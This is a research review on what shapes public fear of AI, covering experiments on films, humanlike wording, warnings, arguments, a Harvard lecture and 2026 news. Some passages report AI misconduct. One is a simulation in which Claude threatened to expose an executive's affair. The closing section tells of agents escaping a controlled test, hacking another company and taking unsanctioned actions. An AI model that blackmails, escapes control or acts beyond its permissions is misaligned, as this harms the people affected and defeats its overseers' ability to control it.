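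Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference to the public as a whole. With 500 people in each half, the survey had a good chance of detecting an effect of the reminder of about 0.2 standard deviations or larger, but could have missed a smaller one. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more opposed still if they had just answered the questions about films. This happened only among the keenest viewers. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or military reasons.

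The result for keen viewers is less certain than the result for everyone, because it comes from a small part of the sample, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will find a difference in one of them by chance. It still makes sense, because a list of film titles can only remind people of films they remember.

The lack of a general effect also has two possible explanations. Films may have no influence on what people think about autonomous weapons, or the *Terminator* picture may be so familiar that the phrase "autonomous weapon" brings it to mind even without a reminder. An experiment that adds a reminder can't distinguish between these explanations, because it can't remove what people already know.

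Pictures may affect opinions of AI more when the accompanying text conveys the same message. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment within a nationally representative online survey of Americans. Some people read a text describing AI as a source of social progress, and others read one describing it as a Pandora's box, a danger that can't be contained once released. The researchers also varied the illustration, showing virtual assistants, personal robots, menacing film AIs such as Skynet, or no picture. The progress text produced more support for AI than the Pandora's box text. Support was lowest among people who saw the Pandora's box text with the menacing film AIs, and highest among those who saw the progress text with the friendlier machines. So a still from a film may strengthen a warning that someone is already making, a smaller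 role than critics of "killer robots" have in mind.

### A picture to think with

When Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 respondents for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11% mentioned science fiction. Only 35 people (under 2%) named Skynet or the *Terminator* films. Nearly half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". Some of the 554 people who wrote "robots" were presumably picturing robots from films, since few Americans had seen a humanlike robot in person by 2020. People who described AI as a danger to society were less supportive of it than other respondents, but people who mentioned science fiction were not.

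Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked much more closely at how people use these pictures. (Pinter is the Robert Pintér who wrote the Hungarian review.) They interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 in Budapest, half before ChatGPT came out (October 2021 to April 2022) and half after (October 2024 to February 2025). None were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

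The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good long-term future with AI and robots, however unlikely. They asked separately what the student expected to happen. Most surveys include only the second kind of question, so they can't show whether a person who can picture a robot uprising in detail also expects one.

Of the 60 students interviewed, 50 brought up science fiction without being prompted. The students easily imagined bad futures, describing cities in flames, civil war between humans and robots, and machine dictatorships, often with plots taken from films. About a third used a title as shorthand, and one answered the question about a bad future with "Like the Matrix!" Eight said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it. Students could also be influenced by films they had not watched. One said, "I haven't seen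 Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others knew the takeover plot from friends or from jokes on the internet.

The students described good futures in much less detail. They hoped for better healthcare, better schools and less housework, and several described little more than a smarter version of the homes they already had. They rarely cited fiction for these futures, naming only *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, although *Elysium* is largely dystopian. More than half the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

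Only two students considered science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others saw some truth in it but thought the films exaggerated enormously. They typically considered the worst scenarios unlikely and 100 to 200 years away, while a moderately pleasant future with helpful machines seemed achievable. One student first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection she didn't expect things to turn out that way.

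Fiction seems to shape what people can picture more than what they expect. The main evidence is that the same students could describe a robot war in detail and then say that they didn't believe in it. That is a little surprising, because people often judge an event to be more likely when they can easily bring it to mind, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. The students seem to have corrected for it, perhaps because they knew the picture came from fiction. According to Pintér, Hughes and Kitzinger had noticed much the same in 20 British focus groups on genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology, where people often used science fiction as a metaphor or a joke and seldom as a source of facts.

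People can imagine an AI catastrophe without expecting one, which also helps to explain why so few Britons named AI when Rethink Priorities asked them for likely causes of human extinction. Most of them could surely have described a robot uprising if asked what a film about the end of the world might show.

We can't tell from the Budapest interviews how much fiction contributes, even to what people imagine. Asking students to describe a very bad future decades away encourages them to draw on film plots, which is probably why 83% of them mentioned science fiction, compared with only 11% of Brewer's respondents. Bad futures may also be easier to describe than good ones, whatever the subject, because a disaster has more of a plot than a contented life. To find out how much of that difference comes from films, Vicsek and Pinter would need to compare AI with a technology that has inspired few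 of them. The students were also young, educated and from one city, and older or less educated people may separate fiction from forecasts less carefully.

Experience of real AI seems to weaken the films' influence. In the first round of interviews, many students had used nothing more advanced than a voice assistant, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about AI. In the second round, they talked more about ChatGPT and about more immediate problems such as misinformation, unfair automated decisions and lost jobs. Some said that using AI had shown them how exaggerated the films were, but others took ChatGPT's fluency as a sign that the films might have been right. The comparison is only suggestive, because each round involved different students and much besides ChatGPT had changed by 2024.

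Fiction can even make people less worried. A few students found the films so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. Someone who warns that AI systems could escape human control has to explain how the warning differs from the plot of *The Terminator*, whether or not the film persuaded anyone that AI is dangerous.

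Hopeful stories about AI can also cause concern. Cave and Coughlan's *Scary Robots* surveyed a nationally representative British sample about eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. Pintér reports that only two of the eight, a life without compulsory work and a life without death, aroused more excitement than concern. People evidently brought their own worries to the other two hopeful stories.

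### People choose what they watch

Surveys that compare heavy and light viewers all have the same weakness, which is that the viewers chose their own films. People who are already uneasy about machines may enjoy stories that take the unease seriously, which would create a link between viewing and fear even if the films had no effect. People who love technology may watch any film about robots, which could hide a real effect. Young and Carpenter found, for instance, that people who had seen frightening films such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons than people who had seen the hopeful *Star Trek*. The films may have influenced their views, or people with different views of technology may have chosen different films.

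Film-makers also respond to what audiences already fear. In Marketplace's *Why AI is Hollywood's favorite monster* (2024), the journalist Shira Ovide described a loop in which real anxieties, such as those about atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion, influence films about technology, which then influence how people feel about it. Pintér traces the basic plots to myths far older than cinema, such as that of Prometheus, who gave humans fire and suffered for it.

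Ovide added that Americans were more optimistic about AI in the mid-1980s, when it was mostly science fiction, than they were in recent Monmouth University polls. This counts against the claim that films are the main cause of fear, since people then encountered AI almost entirely in fiction. A defender of cultivation theory could reply that *The Terminator* had only just come out and that its effects took decades to build up. But AI itself also changed over those decades, and the trend in opinion isn't enough to separate the effects of that change from those of the film.

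Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. Chinese newspapers were less likely than American ones to present AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a threat. Curran and colleagues, whose study Pintér summarises, attributed this partly to China's lack of a tradition of apocalyptic stories about AI. But China and the United States differ in many other ways, including what their newspapers are free to print, so fiction is only one possible explanation.

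Random assignment would remove the problem. Researchers could show *The Terminator* to half of a group and an equally tense thriller without any AI to the other half, then ask everyone about AI a few weeks later. The thriller needs to be equally tense because a frightening film might make people more anxious about everything for a while. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with a full film or series about dangerous AI. Pintér's review describes none, and Pintér notes that experiments on science fiction and attitudes are scarce and that long-term studies are missing. However, the review omits the experiment with *Robot & Frank*, so it may have missed others.

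The gap has practical causes. To detect an effect as small as 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need about 3,200 people to watch a film of nearly two hours. Those people would also have to be new to the story. Appel and colleagues excluded six volunteers who had already seen or heard of one of their two films, and the same rule would exclude almost everyone from a study of *The Terminator*.

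## Describing and seeing AI as humanlike

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits such as intention, feeling or thought to something that isn't human. Science fiction anthropomorphizes machines, and so does much ordinary talk about real AI. Journalists write that a chatbot "thinks", "wants" something or "lied" to its user, and companies give their products human names. Critics blame anthropomorphism for both excessive trust in AI and exaggerated fear of it.

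### Language, design and perception

Researchers use the word "anthropomorphism" for humanlike language about AI, the humanlike design of a system, and a person's perception of a system as humanlike. A reporter who writes that a chatbot "decided" to refuse a request is using humanlike language. A bank that gives its chatbot a photograph and a friendly manner is using humanlike design. A customer who feels that somebody is listening perceives the chatbot as humanlike, regardless of how it was described or designed.

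Any of the three can occur without the others, though people often confuse them. Someone can say "my car hates cold mornings" without believing that the car has feelings. Two customers can use the same chatbot, and one may feel they are talking to a person while the other feels they are filling in a form. So if people who see AI as humanlike also fear it more, that doesn't show that journalists make people afraid by describing AI in humanlike terms.

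### When people see a mind in a machine

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors influence when people anthropomorphise. The first is elicited agent knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they draw on that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar, especially if it looks or behaves like a person. The second, effectance motivation, is the wish to understand and predict what is going on. Supposing that an erratic machine "wants" something gives its owner a way to guess what it will do next. The third, sociality motivation, is the wish for company, which should make lonely people more likely to see a machine as a companion.

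Chatbots seem well suited to bring out all three. They produce fluent language, which until recently only people did. Few users know how chatbots work, and people can chat with them at any hour.

Fear could also lead to anthropomorphism. People who find AI alarming and unpredictable have a strong motive to predict what it will do, which may lead them to think of it as having intentions. If fear of AI correlates with seeing it as humanlike, either could therefore be causing the other.

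### The case against humanlike language

Critics argue that words such as "understands" and "decides" mislead readers about what AI can do. A reader who takes them literally may trust a chatbot's medical advice because the chatbot seems to understand the illness, or may worry that it will turn on people because it seems to have wishes. On this view, hype and fear both come from overestimating AI. The language can also hide who is responsible. Saying that "the AI" rejected a loan application makes it seem that the bank's managers had no part in the decision.

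Research on other subjects makes this plausible. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on metaphors for crime, in which people who thought of crime as a virus infecting their city favoured rehabilitation more and punishment less than people who thought of it as a beast preying on the city.

Humanlike language can still be useful. Saying that a chess program "is trying to trap your queen" helps a player predict what it will do next, and describing its calculations would take longer and help less. Humanlike language does harm only if readers draw false conclusions from it, and researchers can test whether they do.

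### Changing only the wording

In 2026 researchers ran such a test with 815 people in the United States who had no background in computer science or AI. They took excerpts from published articles and prepared versions with and without humanlike language. Some participants read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and others read about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. One humanlike passage described models that struggled with addition for a long time and then had "an epiphany". Humanlike versions went to 366 people, plain versions to 352, and explicit warnings about AI to the other 97.

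Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI's effect on society, the possibility of losing control of it, and how far testing can make it safe. They also judged who was responsible when AI caused harm, and whether it would replace doctors, teachers and other experts. If humanlike language inflates fear or hype, people who read it should have changed their answers differently from people who read the plain versions.

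They barely did. Among people who read about language models, for example, opinions of AI's effect on society improved by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, whichever version they read.

The researchers calculated Bayes factors because finding no significant difference wouldn't show that the wording had no effect. A Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another, so it can support "no effect" as well as "an effect".

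For example, suppose we pair each reader of a humanlike text with a similar reader of a plain one and note which of them is more worried. If the wording makes no difference, the reader of the humanlike text should be more worried in half of the pairs. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that this happens in 70% of pairs. If we look at ten pairs and it happens in five, the chance of that result is about 25% if the wording makes no difference and about 10% under the rival hypothesis, so the Bayes factor is about 2.4 in favour of no effect. If we continue to 20 pairs and it happens in ten, the chances are about 18% and 3%, and the Bayes factor rises to 5.7. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now consider "no effect" 5.7 times as likely as its rival.

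The researchers' own rival hypothesis was less specific, allowing for effects in either direction, typically up to about half a point on a five-point scale. By convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is inconclusive, above 3 is moderate evidence, and above 10 is strong evidence. The table gives some of the results.

| Question | Humanlike or plain wording, all texts | Humanlike or plain wording, language models only | Before and after the warnings |
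|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | 8.2 for no effect | 6.6 for no effect | 147,324 for a change |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | 8.0 for no effect | 3.1 for no effect | 36.9 for a change |
| Losing control of AI | 7.1 for no effect | 1.9 for no effect | 1.5 for no change |
| AI replacing people (six questions combined) | 9.2 for no effect | 3.3 for no effect | 7.0 for no change |
| AI matching human teachers | 1.8 for no effect | 1.6 for an effect | 1.8 for no change |

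With all the texts pooled, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, a question about whether AI would match human teachers. This is evidence against the claim that humanlike wording by itself does much to frighten people, at least straight away.

The evidence is weaker on loss of control, where the claim matters most. People are unlikely to lose control of a system that recommends films, however a journalist describes it, so the texts about language models are the fairer test. For those texts alone, the Bayes factor was only 1.9, and the groups differed slightly (by 0.13 points) in the direction the critics would expect. That difference could easily be chance, but the experiment can't rule out a small effect.

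The study also could not reliably detect small effects elsewhere. With about 360 people on each side of the comparison, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, but not one of 0.1. The averages could also hide opposite reactions if the same wording made some readers more trusting and others more afraid.

The participants came from a paid online panel whose members don't match the American public in age or education. They read seven or eight pages in one session, and years of headlines might have a larger effect. Most participants had probably also encountered chatbots that call themselves "I", and reading a plain article can't undo that experience.

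An earlier experiment also gave the critics little support. People were no more likely to choose an AI product when it was described in humanlike terms, although the wording seemed to affect how much they trusted some types of product.

### What explicit warnings changed

A text can change opinions of AI within a single session, as happened among the 97 people who read warnings. They read excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak about the dangers, and a report by Anthropic. The report describes a simulation in which the company's AI model, Claude, threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

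Afterwards, these readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on the five-point scale, a tenth of its range. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. The Bayes factor of 147,324 means that the first drop was almost certainly real, but it doesn't measure how large the drop was.

The text had no clear effect on worry about losing control, which is odd because much of it was about that. This may be because the researchers, to avoid repetition, asked different questions about control before and after the reading, and the later ones were more extreme. Before reading, people considered whether humans might come to rely too much on AI, and afterwards whether humans might be unable to turn it off. Someone could easily agree with the first statement and not the second.

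Average agreement fell by 0.29 points among people who read the humanlike text about language models and by 0.42 among those who read the plain one, though neither text was alarming. It fell by only 0.14 among those who read the warnings, which left them about 0.15 to 0.3 points more worried than if their agreement had fallen as much as in the other groups. The inconclusive result is therefore weak evidence that warnings leave this fear unchanged, and they may well increase it.

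The researchers also asked everyone to describe a picture of a chatbot conversation before reading and another afterwards. They used a language model to count the humanlike expressions in these descriptions and checked a sample of the results themselves. People who had read the warnings used more humanlike expressions afterwards (a Bayes factor of 2,671). We would expect this if alarm encourages people to look for intentions in a machine. But the two pictures showed different conversations, which may account for part of the increase. The warnings also described AI as scheming, so readers may have picked up the vocabulary.

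### Trust and unease at once

Written descriptions of AI may matter less than a machine that behaves like a person. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people each ask a chatbot for advice on investing their savings. They randomly varied the chatbot's picture (a computer or a man's photograph), name (a bot number or "David") and manner (mechanical or friendly), then asked participants how humanlike it seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its advice.

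Users rated the most humanlike version of the chatbot 0.57 points higher than the most mechanical one on a seven-point scale of perceived humanlikeness. The friendly manner mattered most, and the name David made no difference. But the design accounted for less than 2% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between users accounted for much more. The design had no detectable effect on trust.

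People who found the chatbot more humanlike felt more warmth towards it and had more confidence in its competence. Although people with more confidence in its competence thought its advice less risky, those who found it more humanlike thought the advice slightly more risky overall.

The arithmetic shows how both can be true. Each extra point of perceived humanlikeness went with 0.22 points more confidence, and each point of confidence went with 0.32 points less perceived risk. Multiplying these gives a reduction in perceived risk of about 0.07 points. But among people with equal confidence in the chatbot, each extra point of humanlikeness went with 0.15 points more perceived risk. Together, the two give a net increase of about 0.08 points, which is tiny on a seven-point scale.

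Which effect was larger depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Among those who rated their knowledge low, the reassuring effect of confidence was slightly larger than the opposing one, so a humanlike adviser seemed a little safer. Among those who rated it high, the opposing effect was clearly larger. Reani and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable users may take a friendly tone as a sign that the adviser is trying to sell them something. Another possible explanation is the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at something that is almost human but not quite.

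These explanations are guesses, because the researchers didn't test them. The results are also only correlations, since nobody can randomly assign people to see a chatbot as humanlike. The extra risk disappeared in some versions of the analysis, and it was the risk of losing money on an investment, which is very different from the risk of losing control of AI.

Still, the general idea is reasonable. People who see something as a person credit it with abilities and purposes of its own, and whether they find that comforting depends on whether it seems to be on their side. Reani and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and McGill in which gambling machines had humanlike features. People who felt powerful saw less risk in gambling on them, and people who felt powerless saw more. If people respond to AI the same way, a humanlike chatbot might reassure a manager who chose to buy it and alarm an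 employee who thinks it is there to replace her.

### Friends, gods and thieves

When people choose their own comparisons for AI, they more often pick friendly ones than frightening ones. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and give a reason. They collected 11,790 usable metaphors and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The largest groups were tools and brains (10% each) and search engines (9%), followed by assistants and robots (8% each). Some people compared AI to a child (4%), a friend (2%) or a god (1%). Only 57 people, about 0.5%, called it a thief, usually because they thought it stole artists' and writers' work.

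The researchers measured how humanlike each metaphor was by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" counts as humanlike. By this measure, the share of humanlike metaphors grew by about a third over the period. The metaphors also became warmer but implied slightly less competence.

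People who chose more humanlike metaphors trusted AI somewhat more, even after the researchers controlled for age, gender, race and use of AI. But trust was more closely related to how warm and competent the metaphor made AI seem. Trust seems to depend on the kind of person AI resembles, since people who called AI a thief trusted it much less than those who called it a friend, although both metaphors are human. Women and non-binary people chose more humanlike metaphors than men but trusted AI less, while older people chose more humanlike metaphors than younger people and trusted it more.

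The trend also counts against humanlike perception as a main cause of fear. YouGov found almost the same level of worry about extinction in 2026 as in 2023, although people had begun to describe AI in more human terms in the meantime. Other changes could have hidden an effect, and Cheng and colleagues measured trust, which is not simply the opposite of fear. Their question probably also discouraged frightening answers. They asked for the best metaphor for how AI *works*, and a person who dreads AI may still say that it works like a search engine. (AI researchers themselves disagree over whether to think of AI as a tool or an agent.)

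### Machines that feel

People can call AI a friend or a thief without believing that it has an inner life. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked about that belief directly. In May 2024, they surveyed 825 US adults, chosen to be nationally representative, and 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view on the world, with experiences such as seeing, hearing, pleasure or pain.

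Few members of the public and few researchers thought that AI was already conscious in 2024. The median estimate of the probability was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The medians rose to 30% and 25% for 2034, and to 60% and 70% for 2100. A belief that AI was conscious was therefore probably not what alarmed most Americans about it in 2024.

Many members of the public and many researchers thought that consciousness would make AI more dangerous. Among the public, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed. Among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. 41% of the public said that developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17% of researchers.

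These answers concern imagined future machines, so they don't show that seeing a mind in today's chatbots makes people afraid. The researchers' figures are also uncertain, because only about 6% of those invited took part. Still, the public and the researchers made similar forecasts, so the public's greater concern can't come from expecting conscious machines much sooner.

One possible reason is that the public sees a closer connection between feeling and ability than researchers do. Most of the public, but not most of the researchers, thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Someone who believes this may expect a machine with feelings to be more capable, and fear it for that reason. Dreksler and colleagues also found no consensus in either group on whether such a machine would treat humanity better.

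## Warnings, arguments and news events

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A warning like this might affect perceived AI risk more than a film does, because it makes a direct claim about the real world and comes from people with relevant expertise. Researchers have tested the effects of headlines, articles, arguments and a public lecture, and pollsters surveyed people during a run of alarming news in 2026. The texts changed people's answers more clearly than the news did.

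### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of such warnings say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, and that this suits the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

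In each experiment, one randomly chosen group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

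The table compares people who read headlines about existential threats with people who read nothing. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would probably have been significant by chance. The p-values below are adjusted for this.

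| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
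| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm rose, although only one of the rises was significant. If warnings about extinction crowded out other worries, the ratings should have fallen. The seventh rating, in the second experiment, fell by 0.42 points. This fall only just missed significance and is the best evidence for the critics, but it didn't reappear in the third experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to see whether their earlier results would replicate.

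The headlines made existential harm seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is typical for such a scale, the effect is a little over 0.2 standard deviations. The result is less certain on the ten-point scale. It also concerns what AI *could* do, not what people expect it to do. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

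However, ratings are a rather lenient test of distraction. Participants can give both bias and extinction the top score, without having to choose between them as newspapers do when filling a front page or legislatures do when scheduling their time. Much of the critics' complaint is about journalists, politicians and funders, whose attention can't be measured by an experiment on individual readers. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

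### From one sentence to a whole article

In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment with pictures of film robots, 59% of people supported developing AI after reading a single hopeful sentence about it, compared with 55% of those who read a single ominous sentence and 58% of those who read neither. The four-point gap between the hopeful and ominous groups is about 0.1 standard deviations.

In May 2024, another team of researchers used much longer texts in a study of an online sample matched to the US census. In that sample, 877 people read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, 829 read one of similar length on its benefits, and 1,330 read only a brief definition. The two articles covered the same topics. On education, for example, the benefits article described teaching tailored to each student, while the risks article warned that students might no longer learn to write.

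Everyone then rated how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and the quality of life on seven-point scales. The article on risks lowered the average rating by 0.80 points and support for further AI development by 0.67. The article on benefits raised them by 0.40 and 0.24. If the ratings of AI's effects had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the article on risks lowered them by about half a standard deviation, which is a large effect. As a share of the scale, this drop was also slightly larger than the drop in ratings of AI's effect on society after the explicit warnings in the 2026 experiment on humanlike language.

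The article on AI's risks had two to three times the effect of the article on its benefits. Reading about the risks also lowered people's faith in science to solve problems and made them agree more strongly that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI. The article on benefits changed neither opinion. People may give more weight to bad information, or they may have already heard about the benefits.

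The figure of 0.5 may be too high. People who have just read that AI will harm education may partly repeat what they read when asked whether it will. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They couldn't do this in the control group, which had no article, so the people left in the reading groups may have been more attentive from the start. Comparing the two article groups with each other largely avoids this second problem, and they still differed by 1.2 points. But the researchers asked their questions right after the reading, so nobody knows how much of that difference would have lasted a week.

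Neither article was mainly about extinction. Campaigners have compared messages about extinction with messages about more familiar harms, but mainly to learn what moves people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 1,063 people.

### Reasoned arguments for existential risk

An argument gives readers premises and a conclusion that follows from them, whereas an article can alarm them with examples. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that people will build or select highly competent AI systems, which will gain the power to achieve their goals. These systems would then control most of the future and direct it in ways that are bad for people. One counterargument is that AI's goals may not be bad for humans. Another is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which few people consider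 an existential risk.

The research group AI Impacts tested these arguments on about 570 Americans in four rounds, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants gave their p(doom), defined as the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and gave their p(doom) again.

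In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 80. Oddly, many of those who became less worried also said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts eventually attributed the lower estimates to the counterarguments it had listed under each argument. When it removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing separate rounds, and AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments.

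Even without counterarguments, the effect was tiny. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average p(doom) rose from 24% by about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect and people changed their answers at random, a gap as large as the one between 20% and 15% would appear about one time in 15.

One of the eleven arguments AI Impacts presented as reasons to think AI might threaten humanity was a decoy, which argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising p(doom), but people rated it the third most compelling. People may be poor judges of arguments, or, as a reader commenting on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested, they may have rated it as an argument that AI will contribute to music, and it is a good argument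 for that.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising p(doom), although campaigners use it often. The argument was that experts take the possibility of extinction seriously, with 5% as an example estimate. Several readers pointed out that this is lower than many participants' own estimates. A 5% estimate from experts may alarm someone who starts at 1%, but someone who starts at 20% would learn that experts are less worried.

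The arguments that ranked highest were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools. Those about AI as a hostile or superior agent ranked lower. This ranking deserves little weight, because a few people answering differently could have reordered it. With 500 people and eleven arguments, each argument had only about 45 readers, of whom about nine would have moved up and seven down.

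The way people entered their answers affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with buttons gave substantially lower probabilities before they had read any of the arguments. Nathan Young, who wrote the arguments with a colleague at AI Impacts, suggested that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably in part by accident, because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice.

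AI Impacts called this a "small and scrappy" poll and did not check it carefully for errors. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their p(doom) from 26% to zero. Answers like that suggest some people's stated probabilities are too unstable to measure a small effect from any argument.

### An evening at Harvard

People who spend an hour on AI danger may respond differently from people who read a paragraph about it in an online survey. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin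 and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveys taken before and after the event.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming nobody outside the companies did much to impede them. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 chose the same range again. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average is the better guide here because the median could only move in large steps.

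| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Chance is a poor explanation for this study's result. Kestin and Soares calculate that a split of 29 rises to 6 falls is 3,734 times more likely if rises really outnumber falls in that proportion than if the two are equally likely. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because they chose the proportion to fit the data perfectly. If every possible proportion is treated as equally plausible beforehand, the Bayes factor is about 588, which is still very strong evidence against rises and falls being equally likely.

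It is hard to tell what caused the change and whom else it applies to. There was no control group to show how people's answers change without the event, but this matters less than usual because the two surveys were little more than an hour apart and outside news is unlikely to have intervened. Something about the evening probably raised the estimates. It could have been Soares's arguments, an hour spent thinking about catastrophe, or a wish to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to agree but doesn't remove it.

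People who left without answering the second survey could also have distorted the result. Kestin and Soares couldn't match 40 of the 129 people who answered the first survey to a second survey, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave. If none of the 40 had changed their minds, the average shift would have been about four points instead of six.

The audience was also very unlike the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The answer format may also have encouraged higher estimates than AI Impacts' buttons did, since five of the seven ranges offered were above 20% and only one was below 5%.

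A lottery for seats would solve the first problem. If 400 people wanted to come and the organisers picked 200 at random, the other 200 could answer the same surveys at home. But the result would still apply only to people who want to hear a talk about a book with that title. The pattern by familiarity should also be treated with some caution, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard a lot of new information may have concluded they hadn't known much before.

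### The summer and autumn of 2026

Real events could be more persuasive than any text because they provide new evidence about what AI systems do. In summer 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company had noticed at first. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that models Anthropic was testing had also taken unsanctioned actions in the real world. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for ways to slow down automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents.

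In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of racing towards superintelligence. Similar resignations had happened before, but this time two colleagues who were staying publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. At about the same time, Anthropic's chief executive called for a joint slowdown.

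People might respond differently to these events. An agent's escape is direct evidence that control failed. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job to issue a warning gives people some reason to think the warning is sincere, whereas a chief executive's warning may look like marketing to the many Americans who don't trust AI companies. Nobody seems to have tested which of these events the public finds most convincing.

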